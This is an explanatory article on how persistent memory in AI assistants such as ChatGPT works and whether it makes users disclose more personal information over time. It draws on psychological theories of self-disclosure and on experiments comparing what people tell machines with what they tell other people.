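# Persistent memory and escalating self-disclosure to AI assistants

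## What is assistant memory, and what is self-disclosure?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can keep details about a user after a conversation ends and use them in later ones. This is called persistent memory, and it is convenient because the user has to explain a diet, a project or a family situation only once. Psychologists call telling someone such things self-disclosure. Between people, disclosure tends to deepen as they get to know each other. Whether something similar happens with software that stores what the user has said is a newer question.

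Dana, an invented user, asks an assistant in their first conversation for dinners that take twenty minutes to cook, and adds that her shifts change every week. The assistant saves a note of this. Two weeks later she asks why she is always tired, and the assistant immediately gives advice on sleeping after a night shift. Dana never said she works nights, but she does, and she replies that nights on the ward are the worst part and that her son is up at six regardless. In the third conversation she asks for a letter to her landlord requesting more time to pay the rent. The assistant's draft already mentions hospital work and a young child, and Dana only has to add that the rent is late because the boy's father moved out in March.

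The assistant has not asked her any personal questions, but its record (everything it has stored about her) now covers her job, her household, a separation and money trouble. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) describe a smaller example from simulations in which one language model plays the user and another the assistant. The user mentions working changing shifts, the assistant assumes this in a later session, and the user confirms it with a new detail, which also goes into the record.

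Dana might also have told an assistant without memory about the separation, because a letter about late rent needs to give a reason. Escalation means that people disclose more over repeated conversations, either by covering more topics or by covering more private ones. It could come from habit, from the task or from memory. To show that memory causes it, researchers need to compare people whose assistant remembers with similar people whose assistant does not.

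### How an assistant remembers

Despite the word "memory", a language model almost never learns about Dana as it talks to her, because chatting doesn't change its parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, describes how the application instead gives the model some text to work from before each reply, called the context. Within a conversation, the application typically sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one. Persistent memory adds text from conversations that ended days or months ago.

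When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it saved entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of a June 2026 update, describes a background process that has, since April 2025, read across past chats and written up what looks useful without the user asking. The model writes the older kind of entry by calling a tool named "bio", which leaves a visible trace. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced these calls in chat histories donated by users. One example entry notes that the user fears failure, particularly over major career decisions.

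Whole transcripts soon exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so most systems condense them. One example is CareCall, a South Korean voice chatbot that phones socially isolated people every week. Its designers chose in advance five topics to remember: health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, explain that a second model summarises each call in a few sentences on these topics. Another component stores the sentences and updates old ones, and the next call starts with them in the model's context.

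A general-purpose assistant usually has no such list. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day Google DeepMind trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) instructed their summariser to record information about the user in as much detail as possible, preferring "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" to a note that the person likes fondue. From the second day on, the summariser merged the old summary with the new conversation. In their main experiment, Kaneko and colleagues instead added each new summary to the earlier ones, which they left unchanged. In their notation, the record after session s is m(s) = m(s−1) ⊕ σ(τ(s)), where τ(s) is the transcript, σ summarises it and ⊕ appends the result. The choice matters for privacy because a record that only grows keeps old guesses next to later corrections, while a merged record can drop the old guesses.

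When the record is large, the system also has to select the notes relevant to the current request. One common method converts each note and the new message into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the meanings are similar. In Loomba and Leong's example, a request for dinner ideas can then retrieve an old note about a gluten allergy, even if the user doesn't mention gluten. Smaller systems skip this step and give the model the whole record, as in the DeepMind trial and Kaneko and colleagues' main experiment.

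Finally, the selected text goes into the context and the model writes its reply. OpenAI illustrates the effect of memory with a question about flash equipment for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the reply is a generic shopping list that leaves the user to check compatibility, while the reply with memory names the user's camera, housing and strobes and recommends a particular trigger. Mistaken memories can affect replies in the same way. Loomba and Leong imagine the allergic user asking for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concluding that the user can eat gluten after all. Once saved, the mistake shapes later recommendations, and nobody may notice the cause.

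### Storing, consulting, mentioning and training

What Dana said can be stored, consulted, mentioned or used for training, and discussions of memory often fail to distinguish them. Storing means keeping the text. Consulting means giving the text to the model when it writes a reply. Mentioning means letting it show in the reply. Training means using chats to adjust a model's parameters.

An assistant can store information about a user without consulting it. Kaneko and colleagues separated the two in their experiment. The software summarised every session into a record in both conditions, but the assistant could read the record during the conversation in only one. Because both conditions stored information in the same way, any difference between their records comes from consulting and its effect on the dialogue. Ordinary users encounter the same distinction in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's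 help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning Memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns it back on. ChatGPT also doesn't consult everything it has stored, but looks for earlier material when that is likely to improve a reply.

Consulting a stored fact without mentioning it is harder to define. The DeepMind prompts instructed the model to tailor its replies to the summary and never to say that it had one. For a user who likes quiet places, the model was to suggest the library as a quiet spot to study without explaining why it thought of that. Kaneko and colleagues count a mention when a reply states something about the user, asks the user to confirm it, or gives advice that would suit only a person for whom it is true. The last form is a presupposition, as when the assistant explained to Dana how to sleep after a night shift. The library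 suggestion would suit nearly anyone, so it probably doesn't count as a mention. An open question about Dana's working hours doesn't count either, because it doesn't suggest an answer.

ChatGPT offers an option called "Don't mention this again", which a user could easily mistake for deletion. The option reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source.

OpenAI has a separate setting for training, so the owner of a personal account can keep memory on and still refuse to have chats used to improve future models. People who worry that "the AI is learning about me" may mean either memory or training, and the remedies differ. Loomba and Leong point out that saved notes sit in something like an ordinary database, where a company can look them up, correct them and erase them. The contents of a trained model are much harder to inspect.

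### What counts as self-disclosure

*Self-Disclosure Here and Now* (Kreiner and Levi-Belz, 2019) reviews several definitions of self-disclosure. The psychologist Sidney Jourard, who did much to establish the concept, used the term to mean communicating personal thoughts and feelings to another person. Other definitions include any information that refers to the self, such as past events and plans. With "someone or something" in place of "another person", the wider definition suits assistants better, because Dana's shift pattern is neither a thought nor a feeling but still reveals a good deal about her.

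Whether a statement counts as self-disclosure also depends on what the listener already knows. Kreiner and Levi-Belz take the example "I'm a relief teacher" from earlier work on conversation. The sentence discloses something to a stranger, but not to a colleague who is arranging the timetable and already knows it. An assistant with memory often has the information already, so a repeated fact may look like disclosure in the transcript but add nothing to the record.

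Researchers describe disclosure by its breadth, the range of topics a person covers, and its depth, how private the disclosures are. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) illustrated depth with generated remarks from a simulated designer. At the lowest level, she chats about getting a latte, which discloses nothing. In successively deeper remarks, she mentions sketches for a new device, says how much she loves handling a prototype, and wonders whether she wants a promotion for the spotlight or for the control. At the deepest level, she says her chest tightens before she sends an email and she feels like a fraud. Kwok and colleagues call the sequence of depths over a conversation a disclosure trajectory, a useful way to think of escalation because depth can rise, level off or fall.

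Disclosures also differ in kind. Factual disclosure gives information about oneself, cognitive disclosure gives opinions and thoughts, and emotional disclosure gives feelings. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) built a chatbot that disclosed things about "itself". Their paper, *Dialoging Resonance*, treats the three kinds as levels of depth, with facts the shallowest and emotions the deepest. One of its example sentences contains both cognitive disclosure (horror films are disgusting) and emotional disclosure (the speaker is too scared to watch them).

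But the kind of disclosure does not always determine its depth. The scoring guide in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) rates information, thoughts and feelings separately, each from 1 to 3. Being 25 and working in a bakery scores 2 for information, while years of insomnia and several failed medications score 3, though both are facts. This second scheme seems better for questions about memory, because a stored fact about someone's health or citizenship can do more harm in the wrong hands than a stored feeling about a film.

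### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to measure self-disclosure is to ask people about it. Jourard's questionnaire had them rate how fully they discussed topics such as money, work and their bodies with a parent, a friend or a lover. The DeepMind trial asked its participants each day how deep and intimate the conversation had been. Such questionnaires are quick and reliable, but they record how people see their own behaviour, usually in hindsight. Kreiner and Levi-Belz cite research on communication skills in which self-reports did not correlate with measured behaviour. Some questionnaires ask about feelings rather than behaviour. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked people how comfortable they felt sharing personal things with chatbots, and separately sorted their messages by how much they disclosed.

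Counting disclosures in transcripts gets closer to what people do. Early studies counted words or minutes. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model split each message into single statements and label those about the speaker as feelings, opinions, experiences or facts. On 65 test utterances, the model's counts differed from those of two human raters by about as much as the raters differed from each other, or slightly more. But this method gives every disclosure equal weight, so a preference for red wine counts as much as a divorce. It is also harder to tell whether a less intimate remark is disclosure at all. *Personally speaking*, a study of disclosure to a conversational assistant, found that raters agreed more on this when the remark was more intimate (a correlation of .42).

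The newest measure ignores the conversation and looks at the record. Kaneko and colleagues gave each simulated user 24 attributes from a real response to a United States census survey, among them age, occupation, income, disability and citizenship. After every fifth session a model read the whole record and guessed all 24. Leakage is the share it got right:

Leak(s) = (1/N) · Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · 1[ŷ(p, s, a) = y(p, a)]

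Here N is the number of users, y(p, a) is the true value of attribute a for user p, and ŷ(p, s, a) is the guess after session s. The bracket equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong guess or "undetermined". The weights wₐ keep overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income, from dominating the total. A model can score some points by always guessing the most common value, so the score means little on its own but is useful for comparing two conditions. Calculating it also requires the true answers, which are easy to get for simulated users but difficult to collect from real ones. The score covers only the listed attributes, so it would miss Dana's exhaustion.

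These methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. In the DeepMind trial, the depth people reported in their conversations increased over time at about the same rate with and without memory, while the count of disclosures rose somewhat faster in the memory group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have shared more without perceiving their conversations as more intimate. A more mundane explanation is that they added opinions and small experiences, which raise the count but need not feel intimate. Leakage can differ from both measures. When Dana mentioned the ward, she made one factual statement that she would hardly have rated as intimate, yet it narrows down her occupation, employment status and likely income. If she had not commented on the night-shift advice, a transcript count would have shown nothing, but the summariser might still have recorded that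 she works nights.

### Why this is an alignment question

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act in the interests of the people they serve, and assistant memory is an everyday case of that problem. The developer chooses what the assistant stores, when it consults the record and how much of the record shows in a reply, while Dana chooses what to share one message at a time. She could judge each reply good, and better than a forgetful assistant would have managed, and still dislike finding her job, her separation and her rent arrears in one file. Ratings of single replies are unlikely to catch this, because reply quality and leakage rose together in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations. They conclude that the provider has to fix the problem, since their simulated users could not get out of the pattern on their own. Akbulut and colleagues propose "reflective endorsement" as a guide,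 roughly whether people still stand by what they shared when they look back on it, and they want assistants to make earlier disclosures easy to find and redact. That would at least let Dana judge her disclosures together as well as one by one, though only after she had made them.

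## Why does disclosure between people deepen?

Psychologists' best-known explanation for why people reveal more to each other over time is social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. They compared a person to an onion. The outer layers hold things that almost anyone may know, such as a job or a taste in films, and the inner layers hold fears, convictions and self-image. As two people get to know each other, disclosure gains depth and breadth, though one can grow without the other. For example, someone might tell a friend everything about her son but never mention money.

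Suppose a new colleague joins Dana's ward. At first the two make small talk about the rota and the coffee, in what Altman and Taylor called the orientation stage. In the exploratory affective stage, they offer opinions on moderately personal subjects, such as how the hospital treats its staff. Many friendships go no further. If theirs reaches the affective stage, Dana may talk about the separation, and the two may start to criticise each other and argue. In the stable stage, they know each other well enough to predict each other's feelings. Altman and Taylor thought people move through the early stages quickly and the later ones much more slowly.

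People decide whether to disclose more by weighing the rewards of an exchange, such as sympathy or advice, against its costs, such as embarrassment or the risk of gossip. They use the result to guess how a bolder disclosure would go. Dana has a reason to mention the rent if her colleague is kind about the separation and tells nobody, but she has a reason to go back to talking about the rota if the whole ward finds out. Altman and Taylor called this retreat de-penetration and expected both the breadth and depth of disclosure to shrink. However, deeper disclosure doesn't always mean that a relationship is going well. Tolstedt and Stokes later found that partners whose relationships were breaking down covered fewer subjects but disclosed more deeply, because they were voicing harsh judgements and strong feelings.

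The theory is a rather loose explanation, since almost anything a listener does could count as a reward. Much of the later research amounts to finding out which rewards matter.

### Liking and closeness

Liking may be one reason disclosure deepens. A 1994 meta-analysis by Collins and Miller found evidence that people like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and come to like someone as a result of confiding in them.

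These links form a loop, which can run even when only one person discloses. If Dana likes her colleague a little, she tells her a little about herself. Confiding makes Dana like the colleague more, so she confides more. The colleague has to listen but doesn't have to confide anything in return.

Some of the growth in liking between people who keep talking may come from repeated contact rather than disclosure. *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction* reports two experiments in which people who had more contact with each other also liked each other more.

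Many of the older experiments on disclosure were short, and in many the "partner" was an actor working for the researchers. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) tested a procedure meant to make two real strangers feel close within a class period. They randomly assigned 50 pairs of students to spend 45 minutes on one of two sets of questions. One set became steadily more personal, starting with the ideal dinner guest and ending with topics such as the last time the student cried in front of someone. The other was small talk, including whether the student preferred digital watches or ones with hands. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 4.06 after the personal questions and 3.25 after the small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

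In two further experiments, Aron and colleagues matched some pairs of students on important attitudes, told some that they would like each other, and told some that getting close was the goal. None of these made a detectable difference to closeness. The experiments could have missed small effects, but what the students talked about clearly mattered more.

The first experiment compared personal topics with trivial ones. Both groups took turns, and in both groups each partner answered every question, so the result doesn't show that closeness depends on reciprocity. It doesn't show escalation either, because the questions dictated how fast the disclosures deepened. The researchers measured closeness afterwards, but not whether the students would then have confided more of their own accord. Seven weeks after the last experiment, 57% of the 58 pairs in a follow-up had talked again at least once,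 though classmates might have done that anyway. Aron and colleagues answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether they had produced real closeness, since loyalty and commitment probably take longer than 45 minutes to develop.

People mostly type to assistants, so it matters whether personal questions also bring people closer in writing. Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Not such fast friends?*, gave the same two sets of questions to 286 pairs of strangers, who talked for 36 minutes either face to face or by text message. Among the texters, closeness averaged 2.89 after the personal questions and 2.48 after small talk. Face to face, the averages were 3.25 and 2.74. Texters disclosed less overall, perhaps simply because typing takes longer, but the personal questions increased their closeness by roughly the same amount. The personal questions did not make people significantly keener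 to see each other again in either setting. This leaves part of the escalation unexplained, because disclosure can only escalate between people who come back.

### Taking turns

Reciprocity means answering a disclosure with one of similar intimacy, as when Dana mentions her separation and her colleague replies that her own marriage ended last year. Psychologists disagree about why people do this. Some think the listener feels obliged to disclose something in return. Others think reciprocity is a convention of conversation, a little like returning a greeting. Still others think people take a disclosure as a sign of trust and respond to that trust.

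Disclosure tends to prompt disclosure, and this exchange may also bring people closer. In *Taking turns*, Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013) had pairs of strangers hold two conversations. Some pairs took turns asking and answering questions throughout. In the others, one person disclosed while the partner listened, and they switched roles for the second conversation. After the first conversation, the turn-takers liked each other more, felt closer and more alike, and enjoyed themselves more than the other pairs did. These differences remained after the second conversation, even though by then everyone had both disclosed and listened.

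The back-and-forth itself seems to help, since switching roles should have closed the gap if people only kept a tally of who had revealed how much. Perhaps people who take turns can answer what the other has just said with a disclosure of their own. *The benefits of turn‐taking reciprocal self‐disclosure in get‐acquainted interactions* describes a similar comparison, which again found more attraction among turn-takers, especially after the first conversation. This time the researchers also asked how responsive the partners had been to each other. This matters because a partner who takes turns both confides and responds, and the format alone can't show whether people value the confiding or the responding.

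### Responsiveness

Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed an answer in 1988 with their intimacy process model. A speaker reveals something, a listener responds, and the speaker interprets the response. She feels closer to the listener if she concludes that the listener understands, accepts and cares about her. Reis and Shaver gave this interpretation more weight than the disclosure or the actual response. Dana's colleague could respond by talking about her own divorce, but even if she means well, this may not make Dana feel closer to her if Dana feels that the conversation is no longer about her own situation.

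*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested the model with diaries. After every conversation of ten minutes or more, students used a short form to rate how much each person had disclosed, how the other person had made them feel, and how close the conversation had felt. The first study covered 1,494 one-to-one conversations by 69 students over a week, and the second covered 3,955 by 89 students over two weeks.

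Disclosure by either person was associated with greater closeness, as the model implies. To estimate how much of this responsiveness explained, the researchers checked whether the links weakened once they accounted for it. In the first study they weakened only slightly, but that study measured responsiveness with a single question about feeling accepted. The second study also asked the students whether they felt that the other person understood and cared for them. Accounting for responsiveness in that study reduced the standardised coefficient from 0.31 to 0.22 for the student's own disclosure and from 0.40 to 0.32 for the partner's.

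Responsiveness accounted for only about 30% of the first link and 20% of the second, and a partner's disclosure still predicted closeness independently of responsiveness. Even these percentages may be too high, because the same student made all the ratings at the same time, and someone who had enjoyed a conversation may have rated everything higher.

Laurenceau and colleagues also compared factual with emotional disclosure. In the second study, emotional disclosure predicted closeness (0.37) and factual disclosure did not (−0.01). Reis and Shaver would have expected this, because expressing a feeling lets the listener accept or reject something about the speaker.

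The diaries measured closeness in each conversation, but not how much the student disclosed in the next one. The model therefore explains escalation only when combined with Collins and Miller's finding that people confide more in those they already like. That step is reasonable, but it means that the usual account of deepening disclosure draws on results from different studies.

### Strangers and co-owners

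Closeness doesn't fully explain disclosure, because people sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they have never told a friend. The usual explanation is that the stranger can't do anything with the information. She doesn't know Dana's landlord or Dana's son's father, and the two will never meet again, so Dana risks little and needn't care much what the stranger thinks of her. In Altman and Taylor's model, when the risk is this low, people can disclose deeply without passing through the usual stages.

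The stranger is safe to confide in because what she remembers can't get back to Dana or reach anyone Dana knows. People often assume it is because she will forget, but she may remember the conversation for years. An assistant without memory is a little like a new stranger in every conversation, even if the company keeps the transcript. With memory, it is more like a commuter who takes the same train every morning and mentions what Dana said yesterday. If people confide in assistants because doing so seems to have no consequences, memory should make them more careful.

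Sandra Petronio's communication privacy management theory, which she began to develop in 1991, gives a more general account of such caution. In her view, people regard private information as something they own, and telling someone makes that person a co-owner. The owners then need rules about who else may know, how much and when. They often leave these rules unstated, and "boundary turbulence" follows when they have different rules in mind or when someone breaks them. For example, a daughter causes turbulence if her father tells the doctor that he no longer smokes and she says that he does.

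The rules bind some confidants more strongly than others. A counsellor has a legal duty to keep a client's secrets, while a barber who hears a customer's life story may feel hardly any obligation. The information may also concern other people, which is partly why Petronio preferred the term "private information" to "self-disclosure". The explanation of the late rent in Dana's letter, for example, is also a fact about the boy's father, whom nobody consulted.

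Disclosure deepens much less automatically in Petronio's theory than in the onion model. People open and close their boundaries according to their culture, motives, situation and the risks they expect. Dana and her colleague could grow closer for years while still keeping one subject private. Keeping a boundary open also takes more than good listening, because the colleague has to handle the information properly afterwards, when Dana isn't there.

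### Recall is not reciprocity

An assistant that recalls a personal detail about a user isn't reciprocating the user's disclosure, however intimate the detail, because it reveals nothing about itself. Suppose Dana has told an assistant that she works nights. When she later asks for help planning her meals, it uses that detail to suggest something she can heat up at four in the morning.

Recalling what someone has disclosed gives them attention, which is a form of responsiveness rather than reciprocity. An old friend who remembers the name of someone's childhood dog is being responsive, but she would have to share something of her own, such as a story about her dog, to reciprocate.

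Memory and self-disclosure are more clearly separate in an assistant than in a friend. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) points out that chatbots have no fears or experiences of their own to disclose. Developers can still make a chatbot produce such disclosures, with or without giving it memory, and users may respond to them. If a study turns on both features at once, researchers can't tell which one affected users.

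Responsiveness is a better fit. Smith and colleagues apply Reis and Shaver's model directly to chatbots and expect users to feel connected if they disclose regularly and find the replies understanding, validating and caring. Remembering what users have said can help a chatbot show understanding, and forgetting it can hurt. In 2025, Smith and colleagues listed poor memory among the reasons people and chatbots could not build a shared history. They also cited an analysis of about 3,000 comments on a forum for Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users complained that they had to keep reminding it of their names and interests. Memory has improved since, but the history is still one-sided because the assistant has a record of Dana and she has learned nothing comparable about it.

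It is less clear that recall makes people feel cared for. When a busy colleague asks a parent how their son's exam went, the question is touching partly because the colleague remembered the exam among many other things. Retrieving a stored note doesn't show that effort. A user who thinks about this may feel understood but not cared for, or may feel watched. But Smith and colleagues describe users who know a chatbot can't care about them and still feel connected to it. Because the model depends on how the speaker interprets the response, argument alone can't settle which reaction is more common.

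Experiments could help distinguish these explanations because each implies different results. If reciprocity drives escalation, an assistant with memory and one without should elicit equal disclosure when both reveal equally little about themselves. If responsiveness drives it, the assistant with memory should elicit more, mainly from users who notice that its replies fit them better, while wrong or badly timed memories should reduce disclosure. If people confide in assistants as they would in a stranger on a train, they should disclose less once they know the assistant has memory, especially on subjects where they have something to lose. These effects could also occur together and partly cancel out, so finding no average difference would not show that memory has no influence.

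*Personally speaking* offers some evidence against the idea that disclosure requires reciprocity. Its participants used a prototype daily planner operated by a hidden person. The planner had minimal social capability and disclosed nothing in return, but participants still disclosed fairly often and kept doing so over several sessions. This doesn't show that responsiveness caused the disclosure, because people who want help planning their day have to describe it.

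Leakage may not require closeness, since a plain fact, such as Dana's remark to the assistant about the ward, can increase it. Factual disclosures did not increase closeness in Laurenceau and colleagues' diary study, so theories of disclosure between people probably explain confiding better than they explain leakage.

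## Do people tell machines more than they tell people?

In conversation experiments, people disclose about as much to artificial agents as to other people, despite the common belief that embarrassing things are easier to tell a machine. On questionnaires, people do disclose more to a computer, especially about sensitive subjects. The usual explanation is that they feel anonymous and unjudged in front of a screen. If that is right, memory could remove this difference, because people may no longer feel anonymous with an assistant that mentions what they said last month.

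### Computer questionnaires

By the early 1970s, researchers were interviewing psychiatric patients by computer and reporting that the patients answered honestly. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared a computer form with a paper form or a face-to-face interview. People disclosed more on the computer, by 0.33 standard deviations on average, or by 0.21 excluding six studies with unusual results.

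The advantage was much larger over face-to-face interviews (0.62 standard deviations) than over paper forms (0.20). A good part of what looks like openness towards machines may therefore be relief at not having to face an interviewer, which paper forms also provide. The advantage was also larger for sensitive information, such as drug use or a criminal record, than for other information (0.35 against 0.16).

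The computer's advantage in eliciting disclosure shrank as computers became common, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to a significantly smaller figure in those from 1992 to 1994. People may have learned to be careful with computers, although the advantage was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than most, than among other adults. Weisband and Kiesler also suggest that newer computer forms looked more like paper ones and may have felt more like a test.

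Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled more recent comparisons of computer and paper questionnaires, covering about 125,000 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. The odds of admitting to things like taking drugs, shoplifting or carrying a weapon were 1.19 times as high on a computer, so if 10% of people admitted to something on paper, about 12% would on a computer. In the American samples, the increase was considerably larger for people who filled in the questionnaire alone than for people in a group, so it seems to matter who might be looking.

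Most of the extra admissions are probably true. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a study that checked students' answers about their grades against university records and found that they hid fewer bad grades in a web survey than on the telephone. But a questionnaire only shows how people answer the questions on it. Dana might tick a box for rent arrears on a form without ever mentioning the separation.

### An interviewer on a screen

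Questionnaires don't reply, so they are a poor stand-in for an assistant. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer that asked about their health. They told some participants that a computer program controlled the interviewer, and the rest that a colleague in another room was operating it like a puppet and could see and hear them. Independently of what participants were told, either a program or a person actually controlled it. This design separates what people believe about the interviewer from how well it holds a conversation.

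People who believed that the interviewer was automatic reported less fear of disclosure and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a person or a computer actually operated it made no difference to either. Both results come from a questionnaire after the interview, not from counts of what people revealed. But the team also published a journal article, and according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people in the computer group also disclosed more openly. The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

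However, the human in this comparison was a hidden stranger who watched on a screen and chose from pre-recorded replies. Someone could easily prefer a program to this stranger and still prefer a friend to a program. The researchers also dropped participants who did not believe the introduction, which, with other exclusions, reduced the sample from 239 to 154. Dropping them makes the effect of belief easier to see, but the two groups may then have differed in more than what the researchers had told them.

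### Little difference in conversation

In more general comparisons, the tendency to tell machines more mostly disappears. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) collects experiments in which people did the same thing with either an artificial agent or a human who performed equally well. In the nine studies that measured self-disclosure, people disclosed an average of 0.025 standard deviations more to the agents (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). In a separate Bayesian analysis, the data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

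The interval includes small differences in either direction, but not an average advantage as large as the 0.33 that Weisband and Kiesler found for computer forms. The main weakness is that most of the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed covered a single conversation and none used generative AI, so the average may not hold for somebody who talks to ChatGPT every day.

The result is a little surprising, because people confide more in those they like, and across the wider set of studies people liked agents less than humans. But the gap in liking was small and uncertain in tasks that consisted mainly of talking, the most relevant ones here.

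An average near zero could also result from two effects that cancel out. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment from Tilburg University, 286 people talked to either a chatbot or a human. Both groups rated their own disclosures as equally intimate. People were less afraid that the chatbot would judge them, but they trusted the human more. Less fear may have made it easier to open up to the chatbot while less trust made it harder. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because only perceived anonymity, not fear or trust, had a direct effect on intimacy.

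In a 2018 experiment with 98 participants, Ho, Hancock and Miner found that disclosing feelings had similar benefits whether people believed they were talking to a chatbot or to a person. This doesn't show whether people tell chatbots more, because they could benefit equally from disclosing different amounts.

### Changing only the label

Telling people that a chatbot is human can increase how much they write to it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people each talked to two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting.

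Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the human name probably worked as a social cue rather than by deceiving them. The result is fragile because the study had only 22 people. They also wrote longer answers to Sam but expressed stronger emotions to D12, so measuring disclosure by emotion instead of word count might reverse the result.

A much larger study had a similar problem with its measures. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) gave students a written version of the personal questions that Aron and colleagues had used with strangers. After answering each question, the students read a partner's answer to it, which a person or a language model had written in advance. The researchers also varied whether they called the partner a human or an AI, regardless of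 who had written the answers.

Students who thought they were dealing with an AI wrote 182 words on average, compared with 198 in the other group. The researchers measured disclosure with software that calculates the share of words in a text that are about the self, emotions and other people. Both groups scored about 34.1, so the AI label made people write less but didn't make what they wrote less personal. The measure is crude, since "I love my sister" scores highly but reveals very little.

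When all the students believed they were writing to a human, those who read the language model's answers scored slightly higher for disclosure than those who read human answers (34.8 versus 33.3), a difference that was barely statistically significant. But the model's answers contained more self-disclosure than the human ones, so the students may have disclosed more in return, and a human who wrote the same answers might have had the same effect.

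Neither the label nor the partner seems to change what people talk about. In *Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics Across Human, Robotic, and Disembodied Conversational Partners*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) analysed transcripts from three experiments in which people disclosed things to a human, a humanoid robot or an agent without a body. The themes did not differ significantly between partners, and people expressed themselves in very similar ways. The set-up of the experiments may have steered the conversations, and people left to themselves might raise different subjects with a machine.

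### Sensitive subjects

Questionnaire results suggest that people should be especially likely to tell a machine more than they tell a person when the subject is sensitive. There is some evidence for this in conversation too. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), which is about conversational user interfaces such as chatbots and voice assistants, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to either a human interviewer or an agent with a body.

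*The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact* (Zhou and Li, 2024) reports three marketing experiments in which people worried less about the impression they made on a chatbot than on a human agent, and were therefore more willing to interact with the chatbot. This applied mainly to self-conscious people and to situations involving sensitive information. Disclosure requires a willingness to interact, but that willingness doesn't show that people disclose more.

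Health fits less well with the idea that people tell machines more. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), 373 people imagined a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor over chat or a chatbot. It ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" People were most willing to disclose to the doctor in person (4.78), followed by the doctor over chat (4.23) and then the chatbot (3.85). They also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot.

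Alsaad and colleagues conclude that worries about trust outweigh any relief at talking to a machine when the stakes are high, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor over chat was not statistically significant, and many people in the doctor-over-chat group thought they were dealing with a machine anyway. The clear difference was between meeting a doctor and typing. Typing may reduce disclosure by itself, since *Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis of communication between people, found that they disclosed more face to face than through a computer. All of the participants in Alsaad's study were also predicting what they would do, and people who say they would rather tell a doctor about hearing voices may still put off making the appointment.

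The machine's appearance may matter as well. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment in which people answered a computer "counsellor" that appeared either as text or as a talking face, and they revealed less to the face. This fits the finding about shame and the voice without a body. But Weisband and Kiesler also mention an unpublished study in which a small picture of the interviewer did not inhibit people, and in Warren-Smith and colleagues' experiment a human name made people write more. So human touches don't always seem to make people more guarded. Perhaps a face reminds people that someone could judge them, while a friendly name mainly makes them feel that an answer is worth the effort.

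### Unjudged or anonymous?

People who already like confiding in machines tend to cite fear of judgment as a reason. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study with users of AI companions, one autistic participant felt safer sharing things with an AI because people judged them for oversharing. Another held back less with the AI than with a therapist, and could also talk to it for hours instead of one hour every other week. Availability alone may lead people to tell a machine more in total, even if they would be just as frank with a person who was equally available.

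*Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) asked mothers why they had turned from Facebook groups to language models for advice. The groups allowed anonymous posts, although administrators could see who had written them. One mother said that hostile comments would hurt her even if nobody knew who she was.

Both studies asked people who had chosen to use AI, so they can explain why machines appeal to these users but can't show that people in general disclose more to machines than to other people. The mothers' answers are useful mainly because they distinguish feeling unjudged from feeling anonymous, which discussions of machines often treat as the same. Dana's name is on her account and on the letter to her landlord, for example, but she may still feel that the assistant won't think less of her for being late with the rent.

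Gnambs and Kaspar also distinguish anonymity, which means that nobody can connect an answer to the person who gave it, from confidentiality, which means that the wrong people won't see it. They cite research in which people considered computer and paper questionnaires equally anonymous but the computer more confidential. For example, a teenager filling in a paper form at school may worry less about the researchers than about a classmate at the next desk seeing the answers.

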